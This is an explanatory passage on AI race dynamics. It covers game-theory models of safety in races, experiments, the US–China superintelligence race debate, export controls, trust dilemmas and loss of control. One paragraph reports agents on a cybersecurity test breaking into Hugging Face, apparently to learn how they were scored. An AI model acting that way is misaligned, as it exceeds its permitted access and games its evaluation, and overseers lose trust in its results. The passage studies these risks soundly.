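Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and would like to spend its lead on safety. It can do so only up to the point where the second team would rather gamble than lose. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff if it wins that way. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when

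s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

As before, s can't exceed 1. For example, with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses s = 0.6. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3, but it would also get 0.3 if it lost.

A big lead therefore makes the leader safe, and a tie is as dangerous as possible. When μ = 1, the average gap between two teams is one third. At e = 1 the leader's average safety is also one third, so the average risk is about 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing.

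The remaining case, in which each team knows only its own capability, is the closest to a race between secretive laboratories. A team with capability x wins if every other team is weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose all teams choose safety in proportion to capability, s = kx. Their scores are then bunched more closely than their capabilities, by a factor of 1 − k, so a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals. Balancing the gain from the cut against its cost gives

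se(n − 1)/(1 − k) = x, so s = x/(ne − e + 1)

Stronger teams take more precautions than weaker ones. When two teams have e = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its own capability. The stronger team is more likely to win, which lowers the risk, but with μ = 1 the average risk of disaster is still 67%.

These derivations agree with the formulas in the paper. For μ = 1 they give the following probabilities of disaster.

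| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. In the table, openness is safer at an enmity of 0.5, and the two are equally safe at an enmity of 1. Secrecy is safer when enmity is high and skill matters more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 33% under secrecy, 42% under openness and zero under ignorance. This is because secrecy is dangerous only when the winner is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.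 Openness is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which remains fairly common even when μ is large.

Adding teams raises the risk under both ignorance and openness. Under secrecy, it can lower the risk if skill matters enough, because the best team is more likely to be highly skilled when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

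Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust, sharing technology and favouring lines of research in which teams gain little by being reckless. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, and making defeat less harmful to the losers is one way to lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to study one such arrangement, in which firms promise in advance to share any extreme profits.

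### Which assumptions produce the danger

The 50% and 80% figures follow from values of μ and e chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured either parameter in the real world. The direction of the results depends on assumptions that are easier to judge.

In the model, a single winner takes the whole prize and poses all the danger. This assumption can make the race look more dangerous than it is, because if the second company to build a powerful AI could still earn nearly as much as the first, enmity would be low and the race would be mild. But in reality losers can cause accidents too, so the assumption can also make the race look safer than it is.

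The model also has only one round, so teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to what a rival does or learn from a near miss. The self-driving car companies in the previous section, by contrast, could learn from one another's crashes.

Finally, every team in the model knows exactly how much speed it gives up for each gain in safety, and how much danger it avoids. Real developers disagree enormously about both. Some safety work may also help a company compete, because customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions, in which case that work involves no trade-off.

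### When luck matters

In the 2013 model a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the other side a chance. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md))

The number m measures how "decisive" the race is. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, so cutting corners on safety does not improve a state's chances. At m = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the state with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that under openness the leader's safety in this limit is Δ/e, as in the 2013 model.

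Once luck is added to the model, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races, while total ignorance is still at least as safe as secrecy. In the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the switch comes at about m = 6. If states can see that they are close in a decisive race, both have a strong reason to cut corners. That reason weakens quickly as luck plays a larger part, and openness has the advantage that a state far behind can see there is little point in taking risks.

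They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own care but gets only part of the benefit.

The paper illustrates the theory with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving that it had them, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. Because of this secrecy, the United States acted recklessly, rushing to build its own missiles while wrongly believing it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off a race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers don't try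 to catch up. These examples make the theory easier to believe, but they can't test it because there is only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy. Building a thousand missiles is also a different kind of outcome from skipping safety checks.

It is hard to say how decisive the race to transformative AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when researchers know what it takes to succeed, as when a new technology refines an old one. Leading laboratories now improve broadly similar kinds of models, which suggests that the race is more decisive than it was in 2013 and that openness could therefore do more harm. The conclusion about openness holds only if developers can't react to what they see.

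### When a lead makes the leader safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states over many periods. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can use its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands well. Each state has a fixed chance of learning more in every period, and a state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

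In the 2013 model, a longer lead always makes the leader more careful. Stafford and colleagues find that a lead reduces the overall risk only if the laggard holds back, which it does when enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak to win. A hostile laggard with a fairly capable system may deploy it at once, even knowing it is unsafe, because it expects to lose if it waits. The leader may then hurry as well, partly to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In that case the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands.

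The model also implies that making AI safer can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their newest version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. A safety breakthrough that reduced the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start deploying AI they had previously considered too dangerous. Further improvements would eventually bring the risk down again. These figures are optimistic, since the paper considers the safest equilibrium wherever there are several.

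Sharing knowledge can sometimes prevent the race. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of coming first are high, whether it works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Models from 2026

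*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, while a firm's top speed is 1. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

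The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race, which the paper summarises as an effective hazard λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

In one example α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore slows down only if it expects its rival to do so too. (The next section describes a similar problem of trust between states.) So in the middle range firms may race only because each expects the other to. This is more hopeful than the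 2013 model, in which a team gained by cutting corners even if the other team was perfectly careful.

Information about rivals also has the opposite effect here from the one it has in the 2013 model. If firms can hide new AI models for a while before deploying them, a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that, over a range of intermediate risks, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. In the 2013 model, teams that see each other's capability can use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In a race with many moves, they can also use it to detect and respond to a rival that breaks away, which makes restraint less risky. This seems to describe AI developers better, since they release new models and watch one another continually.

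*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three laboratories, from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule bound all three, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If every laboratory instead spent a quarter of its compute on safety without slowing the race, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

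The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of the competition until the laboratories chose to race at that speed. The calculation shows how much a common rule could achieve if that scenario were right. The comparison of causes is more informative. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for first place, and the rest to each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

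Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every discovery immediately. In this ideal case, nobody can get ahead by any means, so there is nothing to gain by hurrying. This result is compatible with the 2013 model, in which teams of equal capability take no precautions at all because they can still win by cutting corners. Real laboratories publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and Gan accepts that they fall well short of the ideal case.

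*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how the states value the outcomes, both pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. Pausing becomes rational once losing control of superintelligence looks bad enough compared with losing the race. Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance on earlier models, but the 2013 model already included much of it in the form of low enmity. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This is a reason to look carefully at the paper's further claim that governments are coming to see the danger as large enough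 to make pausing rational, though not a reason to doubt the mathematics.

### Experiments with people and language models

All of these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. The game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers who ignore safety move faster and save money.

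In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

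At the 90% maximum, people still often chose Unsafe, even though two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each and two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

They also explored the data afterwards and found other patterns, the clearest of which was imitation. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often when both sides had just played Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).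 For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't prove cause, so "drives" in their title is too strong.

The experiment also leaves out the shared harm that makes the race in the 2013 model troubling. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster would hurt the careful team as well. People might be more cautious if they could harm someone else, or less cautious if they expected to suffer from a rival's recklessness anyway.

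Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, as well as versions with up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Presenting the choices differently could also change what a model did, even though the game was the same. Pham and colleagues therefore treat their results as exploratory, and such simulations cannot yet replace evidence about how AI companies behave.

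## The proposal that the United States race China to advanced AI

Some American researchers, officials and executives think the United States should deliberately race China to advanced AI and win. They expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, and they want that country to be a democracy rather than China. Critics answer that a race could end the United States' lead, start a war, or produce AI that nobody can control. Much of the dispute depends on whether a lead in AI models would bring lasting power and whether China is trying to win the same race.

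### The case for racing

The case for racing rests on Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human level. If the transition from there to superintelligence takes decades, rivals can copy the leader at every stage, and several projects will probably reach superintelligence at about the same time. If it takes days or weeks, a project that starts the transition a few months ahead may finish before its nearest rival has begun.

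Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into advice for the US government in an essay of June 2024, Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. It gets from better models to dominance in four steps:

1. An American laboratory automates AI research and soon has superintelligence, while China is still months or years behind.
2. The laboratory runs billions of copies as scientists and engineers, who get through a century of military progress in less than ten years.
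3. Robots build factories that make more robots, so the leader can also produce weapons in enormous numbers, such as billions of drones.
4. The leader can then destroy its rival's armed forces, including the nuclear weapons, without heavy losses of its own.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as overwhelming as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. If AI improves fast enough, he writes, even "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

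He also argues that a lead makes AI safer. Two countries that are neck and neck have no time to check whether they can control their systems. A country that is two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment, or move much of its compute from building better AI to controlling the AI it has. (The 2013 model in the previous section works the same way, with the leader turning its lead into precautions.)

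In the essay's worst case, a dictatorship develops advanced AI first. Past dictators could lose power because soldiers and police officers sometimes refused their orders. Robots wouldn't refuse, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty, so for the first time a dictatorship might be permanent. Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful", because any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by breaking the treaty first. He would rather the United States won the race and then set the rules, much as it did when it offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons.

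*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea soon reached Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a policy group, wrote that the world's two largest economies were already competing openly for leadership in AGI, and called for measures to keep the United States dominant. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*.

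The proposals in these documents differ. The commission wanted a crash programme to build AGI. The Action Plan covered the whole AI industry and relied on less regulation and more data centres. A government can try to keep its companies ahead in technology generally without aiming for superintelligence, let alone trying to reach it before anyone knows how to control it. Most of the objections below are to the narrower race to superintelligence.

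### Whether better models would bring dominance

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the coalition's lead consisted of weapons it had already built and troops who had trained with them for years, while a lead in AI models is at first only a lead in designing things. A better precedent may be the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It had few bombs and little desire for another war, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe.

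*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes how either Washington or Beijing could lose power as well as gain it, and doesn't treat dominance as automatic. For *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, who often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut.

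The OpenAI paper asks whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and finds no sound basis for an answer. A lead might matter because models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing all at once, so the first developer to pass one important threshold may be the first to pass many. But a country could spend heavily on the wrong kind of AI. Or it could have ample compute scattered among private companies, with no quick way to use it in a crisis. A rival with less compute but closer ties between its companies and its army might then do better.

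Pruet and colleagues then distinguish between gradual and abrupt progress. If capabilities rise smoothly with compute, a country that is slightly behind has slightly worse AI, and the balance of power shifts slowly. If they jump at some threshold, the first country to pass it could have capabilities its rival can't match. Progress could also be "spiky", with AI extraordinary at a few things and ordinary at the rest. Hacking is the obvious candidate for such a strength, since it needs no factories. So the first two steps in Aschenbrenner's argument could give a country a real but narrow advantage even if the other two took decades.

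Economic dominance is easier to model than military dominance. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates a leading economy and a following one after the arrival of AGI that can do any human job. The follower imitates, which tends to close the gap. But better AI gets more use, and more use produces data and experience that improve the AI further. When hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't improve itself, the gap widens if

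βρ > λ₁λ₂

Here β is how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. λ₁ and λ₂ are the speeds at which the gaps in quality and in use would otherwise close. Suppose both speeds are 0.2 a year, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is more than 0.04, and the leader pulls away even though its AI never improves itself.

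Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran thousands of random combinations. In about 20% of runs, the two economies moved back towards parity. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. About 96% of these cases involved AI that improves itself.

The percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose more than what is likely to happen. Sytsma let β and ρ vary between 0 and 1, so their product averages 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ can be at most about 0.11. Most runs were therefore likely to diverge from the start. Sytsma does not claim to be forecasting, and the model also assumes that people keep control of AI. The model's results on timing are more useful. Even with self-improving AI, the extreme gap took about ten years to open on average, which would give a rival time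 to respond. That is much longer than the months in Aschenbrenner's most dramatic scenario, though a military advantage could come sooner than an economic one.

### Export controls and the compute gap

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls work because few companies can do the hardest steps in producing chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Without those machines Chinese manufacturers can still make AI chips, but they produce fewer good ones, and the chips use more electricity for the same computation.

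The controls grew partly out of worries about safety. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, researchers who wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general had come to focus on China by 2021 or 2022, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner doubted that chips would hold China back for long. He thought its older manufacturing methods were good enough and that electricity would be the main limit on the largest data centres. In ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. The evidence since then suggests that he underestimated the export controls. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, put the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. *Competing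 AI strategies for the US and China*, from the Brookings Institution, describes American data centres approaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. It concludes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute were all that mattered.

Aschenbrenner thought China could easily steal American models because the laboratories' security was poor. Compute would still matter, because a stolen model needs chips to run on. A country with a tenth of the compute could run about a tenth as many copies of an AI system that does research, and would have a tenth as much compute for experiments.

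The United States has not used this advantage consistently. It has repeatedly loosened the controls, including by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington isn't really racing either. In September 2026, before a visit by Xi Jinping, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) still listed whether to restrict China's access to cutting-edge chips among the decisions to come. Controls and racing are also separate policies. Controls can preserve or widen a country's lead by slowing its rival, so a government could use them and then develop AI slowly itself.

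### What China is trying to do

Most specialists who have written on China's aims think it wants to use AI widely and is not staking everything on superintelligence. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Brookings says that these policymakers and the Chinese industry as a whole concentrate on efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical things, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI.

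Planned spending is consistent with this. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further and concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from subsidies and lighter regulation.

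The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, disagrees. It points out that Beijing and several provinces have had AGI initiatives since 2020, and that a national plan of August 2025 set targets linked to AGI. In its view, the Chinese leadership pursues breakthroughs and wide adoption together because each supports the other. This is hard to judge, partly because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

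Low spending is also ambiguous. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* partly attributes China's different path to constraints on its industry. A country that can't buy enough chips will emphasise efficiency whether or not it wants to build superintelligence, so its behaviour under export controls reveals little about what it would do without them. China could also change its strategy. Aschenbrenner, who never claimed that China was already racing, wrote about what would happen once its leaders "woke up" to AGI, and expected American progress to wake them.

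The argument for racing is partly self-fulfilling. If China isn't yet racing for superintelligence, an American Manhattan Project for AI would give it a strong reason to start. It matters a great deal whether China would start anyway, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be confident about that.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind the race and ask what else follows from them. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

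If both are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to stop it, by force if necessary. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but in that case it isn't racing and the United States has no need to. The project might stay secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might think it could win, but then the race is close and there is no time for safety. Spying doesn't help the leader either. If China can steal the results it keeps pace, and if it can't it has more reason to attack. (A section below covers sabotage and preventive attack.)

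The first of these three points is weaker than the others. China might not understand superintelligence today but could come to understand it in two years. The United States might then want to start early because it expects a race later. But it would need to finish, or become too strong to attack, before China understood, and China would be able to see the data centres being built.

Rendall and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a different argument. They name three dangers: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. On the danger of war, they stress that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might overestimate their strength and enter a crisis expecting to win, perhaps without knowing that the other had already hacked their systems. Taiwan makes this danger worse because it produces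 a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. In Sytsma's simulations, attempts to hold back the leader work much better early on, so a follower who expects to fall behind has a reason not to wait.

The danger of being overtaken also undermines the claim that a lead gives a country time to make its AI safe, because pausing for safety work uses up the lead that provides its military advantage. A country that is six months ahead and pauses for six months is no longer ahead. With a two-year lead it could pause for a while and keep some of the advantage, which is why Aschenbrenner wants a long lead. In late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models were some months behind the leading American models.

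Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the US government would use a lead to improve safety. The Trump administration has promised global AI dominance and, in their view, shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The American plan also ends with the United States either intimidating a nuclear-armed China into accepting rules or disarming it, and both seem difficult.

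### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race isn't inevitable, because the American and Chinese governments are in a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table uses their illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
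|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, because even winning a race risks war and loss of control. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. There are two Nash equilibria: both countries hold back, or both race. The first is far better for both, and they can stay in it if each trusts the other enough.

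A prisoner's dilemma needs only one change. Suppose racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it by racing.

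In the trust dilemma, the amount of trust needed is easy to work out. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p, so p > 1/9

Katzke and Futerman think the United States should stay out of a race if it is at least about 11% confident that China will do the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing, in their view.

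This depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 rather than 2, the United States would still prefer mutual restraint, but it would need to be at least 50% confident that China would hold back. Above 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff is low in the table because Katzke and Futerman think that racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner. An official who thought that American engineers could control superintelligence, and that China wouldn't attack, would assign a higher payoff and see a different game. The two governments therefore have to agree about the dangers as well as trust each other. A government that believed it could win safely might race even if it trusted its rival.

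Inspections are a further problem. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology without searching the whole economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general doesn't meet these conditions but think that superintelligence projects would, because they need enormous and recognisable data centres. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful. Writing about the AGI race in 2025, they placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggested that leading states and companies agree on standards to make military AI recognisable. Today's largest data centres also serve ordinary customers, so military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart than they were for missiles.

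### How a race could lead to loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can't correct. It could happen without a race, but a race makes it more likely. Most obviously, a race leaves less time between building a dangerous system and using it. Laboratories also move staff and compute from safety to capabilities. Governments keep their projects secret, so outside researchers can't find the mistakes, and rivals who might have worked together on safety stop talking. Rendall and colleagues fear that developers would also loosen restraints on the AI itself, since having to ask permission slows a system down.

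Honest disagreement adds to the danger, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Suppose a system is dangerous, and each project has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that somebody turns it on is 10% with one project, 27% with three and 65% with ten. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse".

Katzke and Futerman add that if the racers' own assumptions are right, the danger of losing control of AI is greater. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. Such a system would also probably have to emerge very quickly, because slow progress would let other countries keep up, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Very fast progress would leave less time to adapt safety methods to a much more capable system. It is hard to dispute that losing control of such a system would be severe, but it is less certain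 that fast progress makes this more likely, since AI that speeds up weapons research might speed up safety research as well.

There is some evidence that AI systems break rules to achieve goals. Rendall and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The incident is very different from a superintelligence resisting its makers, and it doesn't show that a race with China was to blame. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review of the evidence by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

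Supporters of a race could answer that a single national project would be safer than the current situation. American laboratories already compete with one another, and the 2013 model implies that teams should merge. A Manhattan Project that absorbed them all would leave fewer optimistic developers to go ahead on their own. But it would also give China a single target to attack and give a few officials control of an extremely powerful technology. Katzke and Futerman think this concentration of power could end American democracy even if the AI worked perfectly.

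### Whether speed would make the situation clearer

Two chapters of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether going fast is dangerous in itself. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals have or intend and may guess wrong. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give everyone a similar idea of what to expect. Once AGI exists, it might also help governments predict one another's behaviour and avoid misunderstandings.

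Miles Brundage replies that unrestrained competition is the danger. Companies are already cutting corners on safety and security to keep up, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. The carelessness that causes minor product flaws today could later let someone steal a system that helps make biological weapons. He expected that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work, which would leave governments very little time to write careful rules.

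Kreps has a point about uncertainty, which caused the American panic over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s described in the previous section. But her argument needs the race to be open as well as fast, and the editors of the collection ask whether competition would make openness less likely. It probably would. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on locking down the laboratories so that China can't steal their work, which would speed up the race and leave Beijing unsure of American progress. The uncertainty also might not end when AGI arrives, because governments could then be just as unsure about who was close to superintelligence.

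### The reply that restraint helps an authoritarian state

Supporters of racing can accept nearly all of these dangers and still want the United States to race. They argue that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, the result will be a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, or one that nobody controls because Beijing was careless. In their view, critics are comparing a race with a peaceful alternative that isn't available.

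The reply is strong against the United States stopping alone, but weaker against most of what the critics propose, which is that both countries hold back and check on each other. The compute gap gives the United States some time to find out whether China would agree. Rendall and colleagues also suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have been bad for everyone. AI safety methods may be harder to share, since a technique that makes a system obey its operators also makes it more useful to them.

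Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a sensible government could still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it and causing human extinction. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which the United States considers just as bad as extinction. Racing then looks better because it carries half the risk of an outcome that bad.

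Small changes to the example reverse its conclusion. If inspections brought the chance of China going ahead below 10%, holding back would be better. The example also assumes that a race can't end in defeat or war. If the chance of either were above about 11%, and both were also as bad as extinction, the total risk of racing would be above 20%.

The conclusion also depends on whether Chinese domination is as bad as extinction. If it were less than half as bad, a 20% chance of domination would count for less than a 10% chance of extinction, and the United States should hold back. People have disagreed about such comparisons since the first atomic bomb. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first test would set the atmosphere on fire, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The later slogan "Better dead than Red"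 expressed the opposite view.

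## Whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing ends with the leading country destroying its rival's nuclear weapons without heavy losses of its own. If AI made that possible, a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise, even a country far behind could still refuse the leader's most serious demands. Studies of particular weapons mostly suggest deterrence would hold, although they tend to assume the weaker side has time to respond. A country might also do something disastrous because it wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

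### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A country that could destroy most of another's weapons but would then lose several of its own cities has little reason to attack. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who called a situation stable when each nation believes that the "tremendous costs" of striking first outweigh the advantage.

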